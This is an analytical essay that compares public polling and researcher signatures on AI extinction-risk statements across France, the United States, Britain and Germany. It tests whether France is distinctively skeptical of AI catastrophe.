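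These examples show that the two attitudes can diverge within a country, but not that this divergence is why France and the United States look so similar on extinction. The middle answers may explain most of the puzzle on their own.

#### Which data would decide

In YouGov's nine-country survey, between 9 and 16 percent of respondents in each country chose robots or AI as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction. The American figure that August was 16 percent, so the French figure could be the same or up to seven points lower. A French figure of 9 percent would be the best evidence yet for the country's reputation. But because respondents were choosing among dangers, greater French worry about another one, such as climate change, could produce the same result.

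A better test would ask the same respondents in France and the United States both Pew's question and Public First's. If the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", explains the puzzle, French and American respondents who feel the same way about AI should be equally likely to see an extinction risk. If feelings about AI and belief in extinction risk are less closely linked in France, the French should be more likely to see the risk than Americans with the same feelings. Detecting a four-point difference among the equally concerned and excited would take at least 3,000 people per country, and more after weighting. Repeating the survey in a month without alarming headlines would also show how much of the apparent agreement on extinction came from the news of September 2026.

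## Comparing support for regulation, and how high AI ranks among worries

The French reputation could still be partly right if the French saw the same danger as Americans but wanted less done about it. In September 2026, 48.3 percent of the French supported a pause in developing the most advanced AI, as Levy reported, almost exactly the American share. But a pause is a drastic and hypothetical measure, and pollsters have asked more often about ordinary rules.

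### Regulation or free development

YouGov asked the clearest question on regulation. It asked people whether it was more important for governments to regulate AI effectively, even if this slows its development, or for companies to be able to develop it freely, even if this leaves the industry less regulated. In a research paper on technology and public opinion in 12 countries, English, Posthofen and colleagues report that a majority chose regulation in every country, including 78 percent of Britons, 71 percent of Americans and 59 percent of Germans.

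The paper gives no French percentage for this question, but it names Romania (55 percent) and Germany as the countries with the least support for regulation. The French figure must therefore be at least 59 percent. This means the French are not unusually opposed to regulation, since their support is no lower than the Germans'. Germany also had the second-highest share in favour of free development, at 19 percent, so the French share can't be higher than that. When Cluster17 asked the French a similar question in February 2025, 14 percent wanted AI to develop freely, the same share that YouGov found in the United States.

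The Mandate survey, which Social Europe presents, questioned nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. It found that 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35 percent across continental Europe. A separate nine-country survey by YouGov also found English-speaking countries more negative than continental ones. YouGov's countries included Australia, Canada and Denmark, while Mandate's included Hungary and Poland.

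YouGov found a similar pattern, and its figures include France. Its net score for AI's effect on society (positive minus negative answers) was −23 in both Britain and the United States, −13 in France and −5 in Germany. The two companies drew separate samples, so the difference between the continent and the English-speaking countries is unlikely to be due to one unusual panel.

Social Europe argues that Britons and Americans want rules to restrain a technology they already consider harmful, while many continental Europeans want guardrails around one they haven't made up their minds about. This fits the many neutral and "don't know" answers that continental Europeans gave Mandate, and it could explain why a public that is fairly calm about AI still wants it regulated. In YouGov's results, Spain was the country most favourable to AI, yet 73 percent of Spaniards preferred regulation to free development,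 more than in the United States.

### Big Tech, Trump and the EU

On one YouGov question, the French were less supportive of enforcing technology rules than the Germans or the British. YouGov asked whether the EU should enforce its regulations on "Big Tech", the largest technology companies, even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, or go easier on them to improve relations with him. Fifty-three percent of the French chose enforcement and 17 percent chose the lighter approach. The figures were 64 and 11 percent in Germany, and 75 and 9 percent in Britain, where the question was about British rules. YouGov did not ask about American rules.

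Among people who gave an opinion, 76 percent of the French wanted enforcement, compared with 85 percent of Germans and 89 percent of Britons, so the larger share of undecided people in France doesn't explain the gap. With samples of 1,000, the margin of error for the gap between France and Germany is about four points.

This is the best evidence so far that the French want less done, although it concerns the power of large companies and relations with Washington, not the dangers of AI. Supporting enforcement also means trusting the EU, and the French trust it to regulate AI much less than Germans do. The Pew Research Center also found high trust in the Netherlands and low trust in Italy, which fits YouGov's finding that 68 percent supported enforcement in the Netherlands and 64 percent in Germany, but only 53 percent in both France and Italy. Four countries are too few to prove a connection,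 but some of the French hesitation may be about who would do the enforcing.

The French are not generally opposed to regulating technology companies. In a YouGov survey, 63 percent of them thought the rules on social media were too relaxed, the highest share in any country surveyed, compared with 61 percent in Britain and 48 percent in the United States. Supporters of the French government want rules too. Among people who voted for Emmanuel Macron in 2022, supporters of a ban on political advertising on social media outnumbered opponents by 38 points, compared with 11 points among those who voted for Marine Le Pen.

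### Google's question about science and industry

A survey paid for by Google gives a very different impression of what people want. Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025. Across all the countries, 58 percent thought it more important to foster advances in science through AI, while 41 percent thought it more important to protect industries through regulation. Ipsos (2026) describes this result as a lean towards innovation.

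The French were among the more enthusiastic Europeans. In Ipsos's country tables, 65 percent chose science and 35 percent chose regulation. Germans split 63 to 37, Britons 54 to 46 and Americans 53 to 44.

The wording favours the first answer. One option was "fostering advancements in science, medicine, and other fields through AI innovation", which almost nobody opposes. The other was "protecting industries that may be impacted by AI through AI regulation", which sounds like help for struggling companies. Someone who wants strict safety tests for powerful AI, but doesn't particularly want to protect industries from it, could reasonably choose the first option. So could someone who thinks good rules would help medicine by making AI tools more reliable. The question makes respondents choose between regulation and scientific progress, and the only reason it gives for regulating is a rather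 weak one.

Google sells AI and would have to follow the rules, so the result suits it, but this does not show that it chose the wording for that reason. The French answers also add up to 100 percent, so nobody was counted as having no opinion. Yet 27 percent of the French told Ipsos they knew nothing at all about AI, the highest share in the 21 countries. Many of them must have answered the question anyway, and the word "medicine" is easy to agree with.

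YouGov's wording is also biased, but in the opposite direction, because it offered "effective" regulations and few people would ask for ineffective ones. Among people who gave an opinion, 91 percent of Britons, 84 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Germans chose regulation in YouGov's version, compared with 46, 45 and 37 percent in Google's. The fieldwork was at most a few months apart, so nearly all of the roughly 40-point difference must come from the questions.

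However, Britons and Americans were more in favour of regulation than Germans in both surveys, which suggests that a biased question can still be useful for comparing countries. Ipsos puts the uncertainty for each country outside the United States at 5.3 points after weighting, which gives about 7.5 points for the difference between two of them. The 11-point gap between France and Britain exceeds that, and the gap between France and the United States is also too large to be chance. The two-point gap between France and Germany is well within that margin, so France again fails the test of distinctiveness.

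| Answer (percent) | US | Britain | France | Germany | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective regulation matters more, even if it slows AI | 71 | 78 | 59–78 | 59 | English and colleagues |
| Free development matters more | 14 | 8 | 19 or less | 19 | English and colleagues |
| Enforce rules on Big Tech despite Trump | not asked | 75 | 53 | 64 | English and colleagues |
| Rules on social media are too relaxed | 48 | 61 | 63 | 63 or less | English and colleagues |
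| Protecting industries through regulation matters more | 44 | 46 | 35 | 37 | Ipsos |
| Technology companies are introducing AI irresponsibly | 58 | 53 | 48 | 46 | Ipsos |

### An independent authority, and jobs

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) uses a survey with a more neutral question, which was whether people supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. The survey was conducted in 2024 and 2025 and covered 24,493 people in 11 countries, including all four compared here. Researchers at universities and institutes in Italy, Denmark, Britain and South Korea designed it.

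A majority in every country wanted an independent AI authority. Support ranged from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain, so at least about six in ten French people wanted one well before the alarming headlines of September 2026. The word "independent" may have raised support in France. In the survey for Google, only 7 percent of the French had a lot of confidence or total confidence in their government to oversee AI in the public interest, against 16 percent of Germans and 19 percent of Britons. Americans were as distrustful as the French.

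Sacchi and Buzzelli also looked at how strictly people wanted to regulate workplace AI in different situations. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without bringing companies any extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the situation changed opinions across the political spectrum, and voters for radical-right parties were as sensitive to it as anyone.

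These scenarios differed in what happened to jobs and profits, but the chance that AI destroys humanity was the same in all of them, so fear of extinction can't explain why support for strict rules rose in one and fell in another. Respondents were thinking about work, as expected when the question is about AI in the workplace, but their answers show how strongly people can want AI regulated for reasons unrelated to survival.

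### Reasons for wanting rules

The French have plenty of such reasons. They were the most pessimistic of the publics YouGov asked about AI's effect on economic growth, with a net score of −14, compared with −10 in Britain, −6 in the United States and +5 in Germany. Forty-seven percent of the French thought AI had been bad for news and the media, slightly fewer than in the other three countries.

Concern about foreign control is another reason people support regulation. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that more than three quarters of respondents in a survey of 15 countries considered it important to keep their data inside their own country. A French person who wants American chatbots regulated for this reason may never have thought about extinction.

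Ipsos also asked people to choose up to three emotions to describe how they felt about what AI would be like in five years. Forty-eight percent of the French chose "distrusting", more than in any of the other 20 countries and far more than in Britain (26 percent). Only 24 percent chose "scared", about the same as in Britain (25) and Germany (21) and slightly fewer than in the United States (30). Distrust is a good reason to want rules, even for people who think AI is too limited to be dangerous.

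None of the questions about regulation focuses on catastrophe. YouGov asks about rules in general, Google about protecting industries, and Sacchi and Buzzelli about a watchdog and jobs. Two other questions do focus on catastrophe, but neither covers what governments should do. Public First asks about the risk that AI destroys humanity, and YouGov asks people to pick the most likely causes of extinction. These polls therefore don't show whether the French want anything done about extinction in particular.

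People who fear AI don't necessarily treat it as a priority. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of American voters thought AI could end humanity but didn't prioritize it. Such voters count as worried in a poll about extinction, but they give politicians little reason to act.

### How high AI ranks

Salience, or how high an issue ranks among people's concerns, should show whether the fears they state matter much to them. Social Europe calls AI a "low-salience but high-intensity issue", meaning that a party can't build a coalition on it but can easily lose one over it.

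AI may rank higher among people's worries than that. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, published in June 2026, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media reports that AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. Common fears included job losses, misuse by bad actors and the loss of human control over advanced AI, and many respondents described AI that "takes control". This is the closest that any survey of general worries comes to covering catastrophe, and it was conducted before the warnings of September.

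But an average over countries as different as Nigeria, Japan and France doesn't show where AI ranks in any one of them. A high ranking also doesn't mean that people have catastrophe in mind. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reports that misinformation, deepfakes and job losses topped the list of Americans' concerns about AI in the same survey. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that more people worried about misinformation, lost jobs and data privacy than about threats to human civilization.

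The survey does rank countries on a broader question, whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, Britain and Germany. France is between the United States and Germany, as in Pew's results, but here it is more negative than Britain. This makes it harder to argue that the French care less than the British.

#### What worries each country

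A monthly Ipsos survey of national worries would be the obvious place to look for a comparison. In Ipsos' *What Worries the World?* (2026), people choose the three topics they find most worrying in their country. The leading answers in June 2026 were:

| Country | Leading worries |
|---|---|
| France | Inflation and crime (38% each) |
| Germany | Poverty and social inequality (37%) |
| Britain | Healthcare and immigration control (34% each) |
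| United States | Inflation (45%), followed by corruption (38%) |

AI is missing because Ipsos doesn't offer it as an option. Ipsos published the full list of 18 topics with the May results. It still includes Covid-19, which an average of 1 percent of people chose. The survey is therefore not evidence that the French rank AI low, and neither is the French political barometer described earlier, which also leaves AI out.

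The survey does give some idea of the worries AI would have to compete with. Only 8 percent of the French thought their economy was in good shape in June, the lowest share in the 30 countries. People with so many other complaints have fewer choices left for AI, whatever they think of the risk. The survey also suggests that jobs are not yet an acute worry in France. In May, 14 percent of the French chose unemployment, the same as in Germany and slightly fewer than in Britain (17 percent) or the United States (19 percent). If the French want rules because they fear losing work to AI, that fear is mostly about the future.

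#### AI on AXA's list of risks

AXA's annual survey, which Ipsos conducts, asks people to rank major risks, including AI, by their possible impact on society over the next five to ten years. AXA's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) found that the general public across 19 countries ranked AI and big data second, behind climate change and up from seventh. Experts ranked AI first for the first time.

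The expert result needs some care, because the experts know a good deal about insurable losses but are not a sample of AI researchers. According to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), 82 percent of the experts consulted for the previous edition worked at AXA, mainly in risk management, and most of the others came from its professional contacts in finance.

Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2024* (2024) put AI and big data tenth among France's future risks, behind risks including climate change, terrorism, cyberattacks, social unrest and pandemics. This ranking is too old to show that the French are indifferent now, because AI rose five places across all countries between 2025 and 2026, and France has probably followed at least part of the way. AXA's category also combines AI with big data, so it includes privacy and surveillance. The question covers the next ten years, so the ranking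 may leave out people who expect a catastrophe later.

#### AI among the causes of extinction

YouGov's question about possible causes of extinction is the only ranking question here that asks specifically about catastrophe. Across the nine countries surveyed, an average of 13 percent of people included robots or AI among their three choices, one point fewer than chose the bees dying out.

This result can't support English and colleagues' conclusion that the public seems unlikely to regard AI as an existential threat. Respondents could choose only three threats, so someone who ranked AI fourth, behind nuclear war (61 percent), climate change (40) and a pandemic (30), couldn't include it.

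People in all nine countries put other dangers first. YouGov's figures ranged only from 9 to 16 percent across the countries, which gives no sign that the French are unusual. Loupia reported that a majority of French people see at least a moderate risk, but many of them could easily worry more about nuclear war or the price of food. Ipsos could find out how much the risk matters to them by adding AI to its monthly list, perhaps in place of Covid-19.

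## Counting French signatures on AI risk statements

Signatures are the best available test of whether French scientists and public figures doubt that AI could be catastrophic. Since 2023, thousands of researchers have signed public warnings about AI and listed their employers, so signatories who work in France can be counted and compared with those in Germany and Britain. Few academics in France signed the warning that is only about extinction, but they are about as common as British and German academics on the one that a French organization helped to launch.

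### What the signers agreed to

Four statements matter most. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called on AI companies to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. It mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control over civilization. It collected 31,810 signatures.

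The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. Its single sentence describes reducing the risk of extinction as a global priority but contains no specific proposal.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released a month later, calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it.

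Signing one of these texts doesn't commit anyone to the others. A researcher who takes extinction seriously may think a six-month pause is unworkable, and someone who finds extinction far-fetched may still want red lines against mass surveillance. People don't always agree even with the text they sign. Impakter's *The Race Against AI* quotes Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who signed the letter calling for a six-month pause but said that the pause was probably not the best idea and that he didn't agree with everything in the letter.

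The 2026 statements are less useful for comparing countries. *Plus de 1 200 salariés d'OpenAI, Google et Anthropic veulent ralentir l'IA* (Boero, 2026) describes a July declaration by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, most of which are American. Counting its French signatures would mainly measure how many French people those companies employ.

In October, Noovo Info's *IA* (2026) reported that 225 researchers were demanding "immediate changes" to prevent major AI incidents. *Deux « parrains de l'IA » et plus de 400 scientifiques* describes an appeal by more than 400 scientists to disconnect AI models from the internet and create an international governing body. Both totals combine all countries, and the demands respond more to recent incidents than to the risk of extinction.

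### Who counts as French

The most obvious way to count French signatures is by nationality, but signers rarely state theirs. Classifying them can also be difficult. Yoshua Bengio, whose name is first on the pause letter and second on the extinction statement, was born in Paris but has spent most of his career in Montreal. If he counts as French, then one of the world's most prominent people warning about AI is French, as is LeCun, the best-known skeptic of those warnings.

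Place of work is easier to check but also gives some odd results. LeCun doesn't count as French because he works in New York. Huw Price, an Australian philosopher, signed the pause letter and the Red Lines call as a Cambridge professor but the extinction statement as an emeritus professor in Bonn, so he counts as British twice and German once.

Another choice is whether to count every signer or only the famous ones. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist in Grenoble, is the only Turing Award winner among signers of the extinction statement who work in France, Germany or Britain. Counting only Turing laureates would give France one signature and the other two countries none, which is too few to show much about a profession.

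Fake names are a smaller problem than they were at first. Early on, the pause letter listed LeCun and Xi Jinping, neither of whom had signed. The Future of Life Institute now confirms email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review each published name. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or can point to a public declaration. The Center for AI Safety says in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that it verified its signers by email or personal contact.

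The most workable rule is to count researchers in any subject at universities and research institutes in each country, including those with a second post abroad. This rule leaves out students, campaigners and company employees. It understates British support in particular, because dozens of people at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, signed the extinction statement.

### The counts

| Statement | Names covered | France | Germany | Britain |
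|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | The first 237 | 11 | 10 | 20 |
| Extinction statement | All those before the page's "Show More" button | 6 | 15 | 45 |
| Extinction statement, only those labelled "AI Scientists" | The same | 3 | 8 | 23 |
| Red Lines call | The whole list | 18 | 18 | 20 |

The pause letter's row comes from *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an unofficial copy, and covers less than 1 percent of the eventual signatures. Famous names come first, so the row represents prominent academics better than the thousands who signed later. The last row comes from Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*. Classifying borderline cases differently would change most of these figures by one or two, and the British 45 by perhaps five, because it includes several people with joint posts.

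Chance affects counts this small. If signatures were independent events, the margin of error for the difference between two counts a and b would be about

1.96 × √(a + b)

For France and Britain, the margin is 14 and the gap is 39 on the extinction statement, compared with 11 and 9 on the pause letter and 12 and 2 on the Red Lines call. Only the first gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. The gap of nine between France and Germany on the extinction statement is almost exactly equal to its margin. The true margins are wider because people ask their colleagues to sign, so signatures aren't independent.

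French academics therefore differ clearly from British ones on one of the three statements, and perhaps from German ones on the same statement. It is the statement most directly about extinction. The difference doesn't extend to the pause letter, although the letter asked for something far more drastic.

The 35 French signatures on the three lists come from 32 people. Only Sifakis, Vincent Corruble and Mounîm El-Yacoubi appear twice. The longer British lists contain 69 people, 13 of whom signed more than one statement. A complete count of the pause letter would raise both numbers, but most people on the lists in both countries seem to have signed only one statement.

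The table doesn't cover the superintelligence statement, which has many more signers. More than 700 people had signed by the launch, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute later reported 134,015 signatures. An earlier total of 71,390 included 5,000 signatures from the campaign group Ekō's version of the same petition.

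*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes or names several people, including the British actor Stephen Fry, the British businessman Richard Branson and a former president of Ireland, but nobody who works in France. That is weak evidence, since an American organization writing a press release will naturally choose names that Americans know.

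### Allowing for the size of the research community

Britain may have more signers because it has more AI researchers. Dividing each country's signers by its number of AI researchers would correct for this, but estimates of that number use different definitions. Some include people who publish at major conferences, while others include anyone whose online profile mentions machine learning. Estimates for two countries are comparable only if they use the same definition.

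Britain would need 1.1 times as many researchers as France (20/18) for the two countries' signing rates to be equal on the Red Lines call, 1.8 times as many on the pause letter, and 7.5 times as many on the extinction statement. The two countries have almost the same population and both have large public research systems, so a ratio of 1.8 might be believable, but 7.5 is not.

Suppose, for illustration, that Germany has 1.5 times as many AI researchers as France and Britain has twice as many. Dividing the German counts by 1.5 and the British counts by 2 gives how many signers each country would have if its research community were the size of France's.

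| Statement | France | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 11 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Extinction statement | 6 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Red Lines call | 18 | 12 | 10 |

France moves from second to first on the pause letter, and from a tie for last to a clear first on the Red Lines call. It stays last on the extinction statement. The ratios are invented, but any plausible ratios would leave France well behind Britain on the extinction statement. Small changes in the ratios would alter the country rankings on the other two.

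Dividing by the number of AI researchers is also not quite fair, because many signers are physicists, philosophers or lawyers. The Center for AI Safety labels each signer as an AI scientist or another notable figure, which allows a fairer comparison. Among AI scientists, Britain leads France 23 to 3, or 7.7 to one, so its lead isn't explained by the philosophers at Oxford.

### The French signers

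Some of the people who signed in France hold senior positions.

| Signer | Position given on the list | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Sifakis | Turing Award winner, research director emeritus at the CNRS in Grenoble | Pause letter, extinction statement |
| Raja Chatila | Professor emeritus of AI, robotics and technology ethics, Sorbonne University | Pause letter |
| Régis Sabbadin | Research director in AI, INRAE and University of Toulouse | Pause letter |
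| Vincent Corruble | Associate professor of computer science, Sorbonne University | Pause letter, extinction statement |
| Simon Thorpe | Research director, CNRS, Toulouse | Extinction statement |
| Mounîm El-Yacoubi | Professor, Institut Polytechnique de Paris | Extinction statement, Red Lines call |
| Anne Alombert | Professor at Université Paris 8, member of the French Digital Council | Red Lines call |
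| Rufin VanRullen | Research director, CNRS | Red Lines call |
| Giuseppe Longo | Professor emeritus, CNRS and École normale supérieure | Red Lines call |

The CNRS is France's national research organization, and INRAE is its institute for agriculture, food and the environment. The other two French signers of the extinction statement are J. Mark Cock, a CNRS research director, and Franck Varenne, a philosopher at the University of Rouen.

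Sifakis is the strongest counterexample to the idea that LeCun speaks for French science. He won the Turing Award eleven years before LeCun did, works in France, and signed both a call for a pause and a warning of extinction. Foreign journalists quote LeCun far more often, probably because he led AI research at Meta and argues about AI risk in English almost every day.

Chatila also has some official standing. A conference programme from OPECST, the French Parliament's office for science and technology, lists him as a member of its scientific council and as introducing the day's discussion of AI. French legislators seeking expert advice could therefore hear from at least one signer of the pause letter.

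The Red Lines list also includes French signatories from business and the civil service. Yann Bonnet is deputy head of Campus Cyber, a cybersecurity center near Paris, and a co-author of the 2018 Villani report, which shaped France's first national AI strategy. Olivier Grisel is a core developer of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. Two AXA employees also signed, one of whom works in AI governance.

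### Who was asked

The Red Lines page lists initial signatories separately from people who joined later, which gives a rare chance to distinguish skeptics from people who were never asked to sign. Organizers normally recruit the initial signatories themselves before a launch, while later signatories hear about the statement from the news, colleagues or local campaigners.

| Researchers on the Red Lines list | France | Germany | Britain |
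|---|---|---|---|
| Initial signatories | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Joined later | 15 | 16 | 6 |

On the first day, the list had nearly five times as many signers from Britain as from France, which on its own would have looked like another sign of French disbelief. Once anyone could sign, more than twice as many researchers joined from France as from Britain. This was partly because the keenest Britons had already signed, but evidently more French and German researchers were willing to sign than the initial list suggested.

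The extinction statement probably resembles that initial list. Of its 45 British academics, 25 have a post at Oxford or Cambridge. Both universities had institutes that studied threats to human survival, and people there had known the American organizers for years. Without those two universities, Britain has 20 signers, compared with 15 for Germany and 6 for France, so the gap between Britain and France is much smaller but remains.

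Clusters appear in the other countries too. Seven of the 15 German signers are at Aachen, Freiburg or Bonn, and three Heidelberg professors signed one after another on the Red Lines page. In France, at least six of the 32 signers work in Toulouse. One enthusiastic professor can make concern look widespread at a university, or even in a small country, by getting colleagues to sign.

Personal contacts affect the signature counts more than language does. The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter in French but not in German, yet the French and German counts were almost equal. Nearly every AI researcher in both countries reads and publishes in English.

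Employers may matter as well. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted in 2023 that LeCun and Meta were missing from the extinction statement. Two Meta employees, one of whom works in marketing, later appeared on it, which is very few for a company with so many AI researchers. Meta's Paris laboratory was among the most prestigious places to do AI research in France. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, chief executive Demis Hassabis was among the first to sign, which must have reassured his staff.

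Embarrassment could also keep people from signing. The Decoder quotes Charlotte Siegmann, co-founder of the think tank KIRA, who supported the statement but conceded that talk of AI ending humanity "can feel like science fiction". A French computer scientist who had just heard officials use that phrase as an insult might prefer not to sign. Others dislike open letters on principle, or don't want their names listed with Elon Musk's, which was third on the pause letter.

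This doesn't explain all of Britain's lead on the extinction statement. The gap among AI scientists is very large, and some of it may well exist because people in Britain are more willing to believe that AI could cause extinction, though we can't tell how much from the signatures.

### What a long list would prove

The French result on the Red Lines call needs the same caution in the other direction. Eighteen researchers are very few compared with the number of scientists at the CNRS alone, and people who care strongly about a subject are the most likely to sign. Thousands of other French researchers could easily disagree with the signers.

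The Red Lines call is also broader than the extinction statement. It warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, so a signer may have had any of these in mind. That could explain why France does better on the Red Lines call without any change in belief. Two other possible explanations are that AI improved a great deal in the two years between the statements, and that French campaigners were now among those asking people to sign.

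### French campaigns and legislators

CeSIA, the French AI safety center that paid for the poll in which 8 percent wanted faster AI development, also helped start the Red Lines call. Its partners were The Future Society, a nonprofit founded by the Frenchman Nicolas Miailhe, and a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. So one of the most prominent international appeals for limits on AI came partly from Paris, in the same year as the summit that confirmed France's reputation for ignoring the danger.

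French campaigners seem to have recruited the later signers. These include four teachers and a classroom assistant from French state schools, a corporal in the Hautes-Pyrénées fire service, a print shop supervisor and an archivist, all people an American nonprofit would be unlikely to approach. Several French popularizers had also signed, including the philosopher Thibaut Giraud, who runs the YouTube channel Monsieur Phi, and they may have led some of their audience to sign.

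Maxime Fournes, another signer, is president of Pause IA, which campaigns to halt the race to build more powerful AI. The group called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026 to demand an international treaty (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*). The route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese one. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, and the group's managing director were among the initial signatories of the Red Lines call. SaferAI is a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

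These organizations are small, but they weaken the claim that nobody in France is raising the alarm. That claim was closer to the truth in 2023, when the organizers of the extinction statement would have found few French partners to help collect signatures.

Legislators' signatures follow a similar pattern. Two members of the House of Lords, Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron, signed the extinction statement, but none of the names counted is a French legislator. Two French members of the European Parliament, David Cormand of the Greens and Christophe Gomart of the conservative Republicans, signed the Red Lines call, so the concern isn't confined to one side of politics. One German member, the Social Democrat Matthias Ecke, also signed.

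In Britain, scores of parliamentarians have called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their numbers reflect both British opinion and the persistence of ControlAI, a London campaign group that organized the appeal and lobbied members of both houses individually. A fair comparison with France would require an equally long effort to lobby members of the National Assembly.

### French refusals

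Very few French scientists have publicly refused to sign. LeCun is the clearest case. When his name appeared on the pause letter, he replied that he had not signed it and disagreed with its premise. He has since said that he isn't worried about extinction at all, so his missing signature does reflect disbelief.

Other skeptics object mainly to how the debate is framed. According to *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?* (Noyon, 2026), they find terms such as "artificial general intelligence" too vague to argue about, and they think talk of the apocalypse distracts from a financial bubble, the loss of skills at work, the concentration of wealth, the carbon footprint of data centers and the military use of AI. Someone with these views might refuse to sign the extinction statement without having a firm opinion on how likely extinction is.

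A count of signatures would not show the position of Noyon, a French journalist who considers himself a skeptic about AI catastrophe but admits to doubts. He compares the argument to the climate debate a decade ago, when people accused those who described a "hothouse" planet of dramatizing the problem. More moderate accounts took over, he writes, but the possibility of catastrophe never quite went away and returned as "tipping points". In September 2026, while joking with colleagues about the chances of everyone dying before 2030, he began to wonder whether they could rule it out.

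### Surveys of researchers

A survey avoids many of these problems because it also reaches people who never sign statements. The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, signed the extinction statement. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more.

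So a good part of the profession takes the risk seriously, including many people who have signed no statement. But those headline figures pool researchers from around the world, so they can't show whether French researchers are more doubtful than British ones.

Breaking the results down by country would not help much. If 4 percent of the respondents worked in France, there would be about 110 of them, and the margin of error on a French figure near 50 percent would be about nine points. A comparison with a British group twice that size would have a margin of more than eleven points. It could detect a gap like the one on the extinction statement, where British signers outnumber French ones by more than seven to one, but not the moderate differences between most national publics.

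Surveying four hundred researchers in each country would reduce the margin of error for a comparison to about seven percentage points. The surveyors would need to draw names at random from the bylines of recent papers and ask for a probability of human extinction by a fixed date. They should also ask whether each researcher had ever been invited to sign a statement, since the answers would show how much of the British lead comes from belief and how much from whom the organizers invited.
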